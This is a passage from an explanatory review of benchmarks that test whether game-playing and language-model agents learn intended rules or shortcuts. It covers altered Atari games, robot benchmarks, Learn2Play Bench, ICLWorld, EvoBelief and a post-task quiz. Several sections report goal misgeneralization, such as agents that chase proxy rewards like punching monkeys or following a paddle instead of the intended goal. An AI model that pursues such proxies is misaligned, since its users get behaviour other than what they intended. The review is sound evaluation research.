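Pong gives the clearest explanation. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height also indicates the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues report earlier work showing that agents learn to use the paddle as a guide to the ball. When the opponent stops moving, the ball is still visible but the paddle no longer indicates its height, and the agent misses shots it used to return. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be following the ball until researchers changed the game.

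The other results have more than one possible explanation. If a boxer turns red, a network may fail to recognise it as the player, so even an agent that knew the rules of boxing perfectly could lose. In Breakout, PPO coped with red bricks but not with a red paddle and ball, so the effect of colour depends on the object. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach a baby kangaroo but also earns points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes those points, so any agent would have lost some of its score. But the agents scored zero, which means they did not make up for the lost points by walking to the baby, even though nothing stood in their way. Blüml and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had learned to hunt monkeys rather than rescue the baby.

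Agents still did well after some changes. IMPALA's average over the altered games stayed above that of human experts, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also had people play. In the shooting game StarGunner, its score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stood still. An agent seems to depend on only some features of its training game, and it isn't possible to tell which ones from its original score.

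Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received lists of objects and their positions instead of raw images. Colour changes had little effect on these agents. The best of them, SCoBots, used a decision tree to choose actions and lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to gameplay still caused large losses. Recognising objects better therefore solves only part of the problem, and a list of positions can still include a misleading cue, such as the position of the opponent's paddle.

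Robot policies show a similar pattern. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed conditions such as the camera's position, the robot's starting posture and the lighting, and found that success rates could fall from 95% to below 30%. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reported that success rates fell from above 90% to zero when the objects, their positions or the instructions changed more substantially.

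Both papers report policies that hardly responded to the instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO*, some policies made the same grasping movement even when the target object had been replaced by an irrelevant one or the instruction was meaningless text. A policy that ignores the instruction will pass any test that only rephrases it, just as the replayer passed the colour swap. Only a new instruction that requires a different action in the same scene can show whether the policy uses the words.

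### Training on one game and testing on another

Training on one game might also help an agent play another with different rules. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on one game at a time and tested them on four. The games were FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes; 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together; Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets; and Minesweeper. Each row in the table is a separate training run, and the scores are multiplied by 100.

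| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the games | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

The model trained on FrozenLake nearly mastered it, scoring 97.7, but did badly at the other three games. A high score in one game is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to play games. The result is not evidence that the model learned a shortcut, because even a complete understanding of FrozenLake would not teach it how to play Minesweeper.

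The gains in the FrozenLake column are harder to explain. Even training on 2048, a sliding-tile game, raised the FrozenLake score by almost 26 points. Perhaps the models learned to read a grid or to write their moves in a format the software accepted. A comparison with a model trained only to give legal moves would show how much of the gain came from learning to play well.

Training on one game can also make a model worse at another, which is called negative transfer. After the model trained on FrozenLake, its score on the game 2048 fell by 2.7 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that it had learned cautious, local moves that suit crossing ice but not a game where each move shifts the whole board. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

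In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues trained models on six categories of visual puzzle and held back two kinds of puzzle from each category for testing. They measured transfer by adding up a model's improvements across all six categories. Training on cognition puzzles, such as mentally rotating objects, produced the largest total improvement, 33.1 points. Training on geometry puzzles produced the smallest, 17.1 points, and lowered scores on algorithmic and other puzzles. They conclude that broad training transfers, while narrow training can hurt performance.

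However, their sum includes a model's improvement in the category it practised. Without that improvement, cognition falls from first place to fifth, with 16.4 points, and algorithmic puzzles lead with 27.8. Geometry remains last with 10.5, so the warning about narrow training is better supported than the claim about which training is broadest. Geometry also had the fewest kinds of puzzle, eight, so the experiment doesn't show whether the content of the puzzles mattered or only the number of kinds.

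### How varied training removes shortcuts

Varied training removes a shortcut by making it earn less reward than the intended rule. Suppose an agent learns the key-and-door game on many levels, and the open door is green in 90% of them. An agent that follows the colour chooses the wrong door in the other 10%. Looking for the padlock works in every level, so it earns more reward and training favours it. If the open door is green in every level, both rules earn the same reward, and which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as which is easier for its network to learn.

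Variety also makes memorisation less useful. Memorising a separate solution for every level takes more capacity as levels are added, while a rule about padlocks takes the same capacity however many levels there are. This fits the CoinRun results, where the small network did worse on its training levels and better on new ones as the number of training levels grew.

Varying the misleading feature during training matters most, and adding levels that all share it will not help. The agent that ignored the moved coin had trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end. By contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. Even with this small variation, running to the end no longer reliably earned the reward. Di Langosco and colleagues also found that agents missed the coin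 less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

An environment's designer can vary only the features they think of or those their generator happens to vary. Someone building CoinRun to study obstacles and jumps had no need to consider the coin's position. Blüml and colleagues raise a related concern that developers may fit agents to the particular changes in their altered games once the collection becomes popular. The agents would then pass the test without becoming more reliable under other changes.

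Training on a much wider range of tasks, however, can produce agents that adapt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world on an enormous number of generated tasks. The tasks differed in their layouts, objects, goals and hidden rules about what happened when certain objects touched. AdA had several attempts at each task and a memory that carried over between them, and the training system kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. On new tasks, with its weights fixed, AdA tried things out, remembered the results and improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did.

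A fixed routine could not earn much reward in these tasks because the hidden rules kept changing. AdA had to learn how to find out the rules, and it learned about each particular task from its own experience during the test. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce more than habits tied to one environment. The new tasks took place in the same world and combined the same kinds of object and rule, so the result does not show that AdA could adapt to every kind of task.

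### Whether reward teaches an agent to switch

An agent may not learn to respond to rule changes even if its training includes them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this by training small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one type of puzzle, the player has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time. In 5% of puzzles the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same under both rules.

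The player therefore has to judge when to stop trying the key. After *k* failures, the probability that the rule has changed is

π(*k*) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*)

This gives the hammer a 21% chance of working after the key fails once and a 57% chance after it fails twice. After one failure, the key still has a 63% chance (0.79 × 0.8), so a player with only one attempt left should try the key again. After two failures, the key's chance is 34%, so the player should switch to the hammer.

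The models first learned from nine million games by a scripted player that switched with probability π(*k*). They copied it closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained them further with a reward for getting out of the room in time. After this training, the models chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two, so they moved towards the better choice in both cases. They did not choose the key more often in both cases, as one might expect because the key usually works.

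This changed when the first set of games rarely contained a timely switch. When the scripted players chose the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions made after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When they chose it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Reward could not strengthen a choice the models almost never made, and it kept strengthening the use of the key. The models lost between a quarter and a half of their already small tendency to switch.

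In reward training, the model makes a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and training strengthens the attempts that earn more than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that group. It can therefore learn to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Before the reward training began, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many such groups to expect in each run. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was about one in ten with 10 expected groups, one in two with about 35, and about nine in ten with 80.

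The number of groups from which the model can learn the switch explains why runs with the same total number of attempts succeeded at different rates. A run with 400 puzzles and 256 attempts at each contains 102,400 attempts, but the rule has changed in only about 20 of those puzzles, so the model can learn the switch from at most about 20 groups. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned it. With the same number of attempts in groups of 4, a run contains 25,600 groups, about 1,280 of them with a changed rule, and 9 of 10 runs learned the switch. All 10 runs that repeated the original 400 puzzles eight times also learned it, because each repetition gave the model another chance to see the hammer succeed.

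More training also helped some runs that had seemed unable to learn to switch. At the level of 1 in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned to do so with four or eight times as much practice, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. An agent that ignores a rule change may therefore have had too few successful examples, rather than a design that prevents it from learning the response.

Runs that succeeded usually learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules, such as the one linking the key to the chest. Of 210 runs, 53 learned all nine, 138 learned none and 19 were in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during the reward training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to try the other tool once the usual one had failed often enough, which is more general than learning which tool opens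 which obstacle.

The puzzles shared a simple structure, which probably made this general rule easier to find. The models were also small, with at most 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues do not expect the figure of 35 to apply elsewhere. They varied the training method and model size in another 910 runs. The number of successful groups a run needed changed, but counting successful groups still predicted success better than counting puzzles or attempts. They have not yet tested this on a large pre-trained model because the one they tried, OLMo-3-7B, could not play whole games reliably.

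## Changing the rules and the surface for language-model agents

Unlike an Atari agent trained from scratch on a single game, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and the tester usually doesn't know what that text contained. A model that plays chess well may be working out good moves or recalling published ones. In *Cards Against Contamination*, AlRashed, Wang and Orabona cite studies that found 25% to 50% of evaluation datasets in training data, and note that the best strategies for popular games are widely available online. They therefore built a benchmark on a new trading card game.

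A model can also do well on a test it has never seen. It might fetch the key in the key-and-door grid on its first attempt because its training text included many examples of keys opening doors. That information is often useful, but it did not come from the grid, and it will be wrong wherever keys work differently. To find out whether a model can learn how an environment works, a tester needs rules that the model could not have learned in training, and preferably some that contradict what it did learn.

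Another approach is to keep a known game and change its vocabulary. SpireBench, by Lowe and Keemink (2026), uses Slay the Spire, a game where the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a paper about the game's sequel, reports that 20 language models played the complete original game at its hardest setting. The best models matched the average human player but were far behind experts.

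Renaming every term in such a game changes only its surface, because the cards still do what they did before. A model that was recalling players' advice about a card by its name should do worse, while a model that reads what the card does should not. The tester also has to run the same model with the old names, since a score under the new names alone doesn't show how much the old names helped. Even then, a model might recognise the game from its structure. The result would also cover only one game, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements.

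### Games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with rules that a model cannot have read about and often would not guess. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, chooses an action and reads the result. It plays most games for five episodes (complete attempts) and the five hardest for ten. Its weights stay fixed, so it can improve only through in-context learning from what the harness carries over between episodes. Because the games are in text, scores do not depend on how well the model interprets images, whereas ARC-AGI-3 scores do.

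Li and colleagues divide each score by a reference score for the game and multiply by 100. For 14 games the reference is the best possible score, and for the other six it is an estimate or a value with only partial proof. They then measure improvement in two ways. If *y*ₜ is the agent's average score in episode *t*, then

- the *learning gain* is the average of the last *k* episodes minus the average of the first *k*, where *k* is 2 in a five-episode game and 3 in a ten-episode game
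- the *learning slope* is the number *β* in the straight line *y*ₜ = *α* + *βt* that best fits all the episodes

Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60. Its learning gain is 60 − 25 = 35, and its learning slope is 11 points per episode. An agent that scores 90 every time has a gain and a slope of zero, though it may know the game better. The two measures therefore show progress rather than knowledge. Li and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. Of these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, with a slope of 5.22. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but had the steepest slope, 6.30.

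To check that progress comes from experience, Li and colleagues also ran agents whose harness discarded everything at the end of each episode. Claude Opus 5 had a slope of −1.08 in this condition and 2.87 when the harness put complete records of earlier episodes into its input. For Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, the slopes were 0.42 without the records and 4.69 with them. So the agents did learn from earlier episodes. But Opus 5 averaged 36.6 even without the records, compared with 48.2 with them. Much of an agent's score in these games therefore comes from what it can guess or find out within a single episode.

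The choice of harness also affected learning. Anthropic's Opus 5 had a slope of 5.13 in OpenCode and 6.59 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a slope of 3.71 in OpenCode and 5.66 in OpenAI's Codex.

Some harnesses condense earlier episodes into lessons instead of keeping the records. Kimi K3 did better on every measure with complete records than with any of the four condensing methods, but Opus 5 had slightly higher average scores with two of those methods than with complete records. The logs include an example of how condensing can go wrong. In GemForge, a game about combining gems, Opus 5 tried to combine jade with opal and failed. The harness turned this single failure into an instruction never to combine upper-tier gems, which ruled out combinations the agent had not tried, including one that would have worked. Li and colleagues caution that this case doesn't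 establish why complete records did better overall.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports little evidence that models learn from repeatedly playing Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Perhaps they would gain more from each discovery in a short text game with a few strange rules.

### New instances under the same rules

In ten of their games, which Li and colleagues call re-shuffled, every episode brings a new instance. In Poisoner, the agent chooses dishes for a king, who accepts or rejects them according to tastes that stay the same while the menu changes. In SynergyCorp, new bosses appear, but the same visible traits indicate how to please them.

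Each re-shuffled game also had a same-instance control, in which the agent played the first instance ten times in a row. An agent can improve in the control by remembering which actions worked, but in the re-shuffled version memory helps only if some of it applies to the new instance. The table gives the learning slopes, starting with the agent whose slope fell most.

| Model | Harness | Same instance | New instances |
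|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |

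Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the instance stayed the same, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the instance changed. Opus 5's rate fell only slightly, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster on new instances than on a repeated one.

Every agent in the table still improved on new instances, so all of them learned something that carried over. Easier later instances alone don't explain the improvement, since Opus 5 without memory had a slope of −0.41 on the same games. An agent that knows the king's tastes can still save effort when the same menu returns by remembering which dish he accepted, so a fall in the slope doesn't prove that the agent relied on a shortcut. The slope on new instances is better evidence of transferable learning than the size of the fall.

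GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest slope on new instances in OpenCode, but in Codex its slope was almost a point per episode higher and it did not fall behind its control. How well an agent transfers what it learns therefore depends partly on its harness.

The logs show what some agents carried over. In one run of Poisoner, the small model GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in episodes 2, 3 and 5. The king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others, but the agent followed its notes and kept choosing the same position. It was repeating a fixed routine, like the replayer in the key-and-door grid, but it adopted that routine during the test. Kimi K3 instead compared the dishes the king had accepted and concluded that sourness did not matter. In the next episode it ruled out temperature, then tested saltiness. Opus 5 worked out a condition involving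 five features of a dish and repeatedly scored 100 by applying it to new menus.

An agent can also learn a rule that is too narrow. In the tenth episode of SynergyCorp, three agents faced the same new bosses and could take 30 actions. Opus 5 used what it had learned about the objects on a boss's desk, often chose an effective action immediately, and scored 137, the best possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent one action testing each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. It had evidently learned that bosses have preferences, but it did not use the desk objects to infer them.

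These are individual cases, and Li and colleagues do not count how often each behaviour occurred. GPT-5 Mini is not in the table, so its fixation on menu positions cannot directly explain any of the slopes there.

### How much three trials can support

Each slope in the table averages three trials per game, and agents vary from trial to trial. Li and colleagues report this variation for the re-shuffled games in their main experiment, where Sonnet 5's slope had a standard deviation of 1.08. An average of three trials then has a standard error of roughly 1.08/√3, or 0.62. If the control varies as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.62 × √2, or 0.88.

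| Model in OpenCode | Change in slope on new instances | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.67 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −2.15 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.94 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.73 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.88 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.59 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +0.41 | 1.6 |

Sonnet 5's fall is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The changes for Kimi K3, Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max are too small to distinguish from no change, so there is no good evidence that Qwen learns faster when the instance varies. The standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because most games in the main experiment lasted five episodes and a line fitted to ten scores varies less than one fitted to five. Even so, the order of the models in the middle is unreliable.

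More trials would shrink these errors, but there would still be only ten games. Li and colleagues give the hardest games triple weight, so two of the ten, Mola Tea and Roadside Observatory, make up 43% of each slope. The Qwen row also omits one game, and the comparison does not include Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average scores in the same harness. Epoch AI instead ran its one board game five times per model, with ten playthroughs in each run, which gives a steadier estimate for that game but no estimate for others.

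### Three rules for the same task

In Learn2Play Bench the agent has to discover the rules, but people who use agents at work are more likely to state or demonstrate a rule and expect the agent to apply it to new material. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 160 tasks. In 110 the agent works on websites or a desktop computer, and in 50 it controls a simulated two-armed robot. Liu and colleagues built all the environments. The agent receives a goal and a rule for reaching it, either as text or as a video of a person following the rule. A program then checks whether the final state satisfies both the goal and the rule.

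Each task has three rule versions, as in these examples:

| Goal | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the title of a revised document | [r8] Title | Title [r8] | r8 - Title |
| Open a safe cell in Minesweeper | The cell whose neighbouring clues have the smallest sum | The cell with the most unopened neighbours | The cell closest to the upper left corner |
| Set two drawers | Open only the upper one | Open only the lower one | Open both |

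Because the starting situation is the same each time, an agent that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one version.

Liu and colleagues also ran a no-rule control, giving three of the models only the goal. The models succeeded on between 2.7% and 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky guesses. In Minesweeper, for example, one model opened the first safe cell it found, which happened to be the one closest to the upper left corner. The control shows that the tasks require the rule. It makes contamination unlikely, since a model that had memorized the answers would not have needed the rule.

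With version C as text, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of the computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra 76%, and the other four models between 24% and 36%. All six did much worse with the robot. Opus 5.5 completed 26%, GPT-6 Astra 24%, and no other model more than 12%.

### Copying a demonstration

An agent that is shown a rule in a video, rather than given it in writing, can pass a test that repeats the video's situation by making the same clicks, without working out the rule. Liu and colleagues therefore tested agents at three levels. REPLAY restores the demonstrated situation, RESAMPLE gives the agent a new instance in the same environment, and RELOCATE moves the task to a similar environment with a different layout and appearance. For a rule about song titles, RESAMPLE uses new songs and RELOCATE uses a different music application.

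The table gives the percentage of successes on the 13 computer tasks that Liu and colleagues ran at both REPLAY and RESAMPLE.

| Model | Text, REPLAY | Text, RESAMPLE | Video, REPLAY | Video, RESAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.9 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 69.2 | 69.2 | 100.0 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.8 | 46.2 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
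| Kimi K3 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 84.6 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.8 | 53.8 | 69.2 | 15.4 |

With video, the four weaker models' average success rate fell from 84.6% to 46.2% on new instances, while the two strongest models solved only one and two fewer tasks. Success with a written rule hardly changed, so the new instances were not simply harder. The weaker models must have got many of their REPLAY successes by copying what they saw.

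The models had usually learned something from the video as well as copying it. On new instances, Qwen, GLM and Kimi did about as well after watching a video as after reading the rule. Copying had helped them get perfect or near-perfect REPLAY scores, but it gave no advantage on new instances. Only DeepSeek's model did far worse with video than with text, which suggests that it rarely extracted the rule from the video.

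With only thirteen tasks, each one is worth 7.7 percentage points. Across all six models, scores fell by 29.5 points with video (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 43.6), so there is little doubt that the fall is real, but its size is uncertain. The table cannot establish that Opus 5.5 transfers better than GPT-6 Astra.

The strongest models scored about the same after moving to another application. On 37 computer tasks with video, Opus 5.5 went from 78.4% at RESAMPLE to 81.1% at RELOCATE, and GPT-6 Astra from 75.7% to 73.0%. The other models improved, and Kimi K3 more than doubled its success rate, from 16.2% to 35.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the second applications are easier to navigate. If so, RELOCATE changes the difficulty as well as the surface, and the easier navigation could hide a drop in scores caused by models failing to carry the rule over.

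### Success under every version

An agent may follow one version of a rule because that version matches what the agent would have done anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore counted the tasks that three models completed under all three versions. The percentages are for 37 computer tasks with video.

| Model | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.6 | 48.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 |
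| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.7 | 24.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Liu and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra's 37.8% is half its success rate under a single rule, which is true of version C, its best. Under version A it completed 18 tasks, and it completed 14 of those under the other two versions as well. So when it could follow version A's rule, it could usually follow the others. Requiring three successes also lowers the figure even if changing the rule has no effect. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each version of a task would complete all three only 51% of the time if its failures were independent.

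The size of a strong model's lead over a weak one also depends heavily on which rule the tester picks. GPT-6 Astra leads GLM-5.3-Flash by 54 percentage points under version C but by only 19 under version A, which is still a clear lead. The main comparison of six models used only version C, which was the easiest version for GPT-6 Astra and the hardest for the other two models in the table.

### A rule that changes without warning

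In both benchmarks the rule stays the same throughout a run. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the rule changes and nobody tells the agent. The agent had to reach a box behind a locked red door and could choose a blue key, a green key or a red decoy. For 20 episodes only the blue key opened the door, and for the next 20 only the green one did.

Two versions of the task had stranger rules. In one, the agent could lift the box only if its hands were empty and the door was shut. In the other, using the key only unlocked the door, and the agent had to put the key down and try the door again to open it.

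Wang and colleagues' harness, also called EvoBelief, keeps a list of rules outside the language model. Each rule gives the result expected when the agent takes a certain action under a certain condition. When the actual result contradicts the prediction, the harness forms new hypotheses and may have the agent run experiments. A hypothesis can guide the agent only after further tests in other episodes support it. The harness can narrow or remove a rule if counterexamples appear later.

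The table compares this harness with two baselines, all using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The first baseline makes predictions with the same model but without learned rules. The second, WorldEvolver, is an existing method that updates a memory of past results. The figures are the percentages of episodes that succeeded before and after the key changed.

| Harness | Odd box, before | Odd box, after | Odd door, before | Odd door, after |
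|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned rules | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| WorldEvolver | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| EvoBelief | 61.7 | 95.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 |

The EvoBelief agent did at least as well after the change as before it. Its earlier figure includes the first episodes, when it was still experimenting with everything. After the change, only its rule about the key was out of date. Because the agent stores rules separately, it could replace that one and keep what it had learned about the box, which still held. This may be why its success with the odd box rose to 95%.

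Wang and colleagues also combined the rule change with a surface change by swapping all the names of colours and rooms. In runs they had not used to develop the system, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes with the ordinary names and 80.8% with the swapped ones, so its rules evidently did not depend on the names.

The experiment does not show whether ordinary language-model agents would notice the change. The other agents almost never succeeded in the first 20 episodes, so they had learned no working rule that could go out of date. Each figure in the table also comes from only three runs of 40 episodes. Much of the result is due to the software, which decides when the evidence for a rule is good enough and when to discard the rule. Haiku's weights never changed, whereas the models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained on the key-and-hammer puzzles had to learn in their weights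 when to give up on the usual tool.

EvoBelief's rules also helped with goals other than the one they came from, which distinguishes a world model from a routine. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent learned from handling bread and lettuce that it could cool an object only while standing at the open fridge. When it later had to cool a mug, it walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. The agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, saw that nothing happened, and never recovered. Over 80% of the decisions that relied on a learned rule were made in a different type of task from the one in which the harness had confirmed the rule.

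### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

An agent can fail because it hasn't learned the rule or because it has learned the rule but can't do what it requires. To distinguish these cases, Liu and colleagues asked the agent a multiple-choice question about the rule after it had watched the video and before it acted. They posed the question in a separate copy of the agent's context so that the answer could not influence the run.

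GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the runs. For robot tasks, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 19.6% of the runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly and succeeded in 5.9% of the runs. Choosing a rule from a list is easier than stating it unprompted, so the agents may have worked out less than these answers suggest. But an agent with no idea of the rule would not have answered almost every question correctly.

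In one robot task, GPT-6 Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a particular colour order. It identified the order and lowered the correct first block into the box, but the block did not settle into place. The agent tried several times to grasp it again, then gave up. A transfer test that recorded only success or failure would count this as a failure to follow the rule.

The gap on computer tasks is harder to interpret because the longer tasks have many steps that don't involve the rule, and an agent can fail at any of them. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit to failed runs in which the agent applied the rule correctly to at least some objects or at the relevant step. Only about 27% of GPT-6 Astra's failed computer runs in the main experiment earned partial credit. In the others, the agent may never have reached the relevant step, or it may have known the rule but not applied it.

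Expectations from pretraining may be one reason an agent does not apply a rule it can identify. Liu and colleagues found that models did far better in the number game 2048 when the rule was to maximise the score or the merged tiles than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. They attribute this to the first two rules being closer to the game's common objectives, though keeping a tile in a corner may just be harder.

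Learn2Play Bench has similar failures of execution, even in a strong model. In Haunted Inn, the agent assigns guests to rooms under hidden taboos. Opus 5 worked out that actors must not stay next to scholars and that guests with lanterns must not have the room with the mirror. It then gave each guest the first safe room and had none left for the last actor. In the next episode it kept rooms free for the guests who were hardest to place. It had known the taboos in both episodes and lacked a plan that took them into account. (Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had changed too, so the rise does not measure the value of the new plan.)

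Where strong and weak agents differ therefore depends on how they get the rule. When they have to discover it, weaker agents more often fail to learn it, as when GPT-5 Mini kept choosing the same menu position, or learn it in a form that applies only to the current instance. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, since it had a higher average score than Kimi K3 but lost more of its slope on new instances. When a text or video supplies the rule, even weak agents can often identify it, and the stronger ones differ by completing more of the work. With a robot, even the strongest agents fail to complete the work.

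An agent can also complete a task without having learned the rule behind it. Wang and colleagues used a simulated laboratory in which the agent has to make a seed grow, and a hidden rule determines which nutrients work. The benchmark scores task completion and knowledge of the rule separately. In the harder version, two of the comparison agents completed 75% of the 12 tasks but scored zero for knowledge, while EvoBelief completed 83% and scored 33% for knowledge. The difference in completion is a single task, so the completion rate alone gave almost no indication of which agent had learned more about the rule.

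## Asking agents what they know about the environment

The most direct way to measure an agent's knowledge separately from its success is to ask it about the environment. ICLWorld did this with the rules in its videos. An evaluator can also give the agent a different kind of problem in the same environment or look for knowledge inside its network.

### A quiz after the tasks

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind ICLWorld, introduced a method called Task-to-Quiz. An agent carries out tasks in a text game, typing commands to walk between rooms, open containers and pick things up, and then answers questions about that game. Software builds each game from a list of facts, so the evaluators have the correct answers from the start. There are 30 games, with 3 to 5 rooms at the easiest level and 16 to 20 at the hardest.

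The software chooses tasks that together cover everything the player can reach, because an agent that only had to fetch something from the next room would see very little of the game. It first writes a candidate task for each reachable room and object, works out a solution, and lists the rooms, objects and interactions involved. For example, fetching an apple from the kitchen might mean crossing the living room and the bedroom and opening a chest, so that task also covers those two rooms and the chest. The software then repeatedly picks the task that adds the most new items, giving objects and interactions more weight than rooms, until everything is covered. This produced 224 tasks.

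The questions come from the same list of facts. The fact that the apple is in the kitchen becomes "Where is the apple?" or "Is the apple in the kitchen?" The 1,967 questions cover five subjects:

- where things are
- which rooms connect
- in which direction one room lies from another
- which key fits which lock
- hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which the agent can discover only by trying to open it

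Each question has a minimum condition, such as having reached the kitchen, so that an agent doesn't lose points for not knowing what it had no chance to observe. For questions whose condition the agent never met, the correct answer is "non-answerable". The quiz score is the percentage of all questions, including these, that the agent answers correctly.

The table gives the results for four models that kept the full record of their play in their input.

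| Model | Tasks completed | Whole quiz | Locations | Connections | Directions | Keys | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 53.1 | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 44.3 | 43.7 |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks (68.75%) but had the lowest quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks and had the highest score. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment.

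### How the quiz can reward an agent for seeing less

Qwen's lead may also come from how unanswerable questions are scored. An agent that never left the first room and answered "non-answerable" to everything would get a nearly perfect score while knowing almost nothing about the game, because almost every question would count as unanswerable for it.

The same effect can distort comparisons between more ordinary agents. If *u* is the share of questions that are unanswerable for an agent, *a* its accuracy on the answerable ones and *b* its accuracy on the unanswerable ones, then

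quiz score = (1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*

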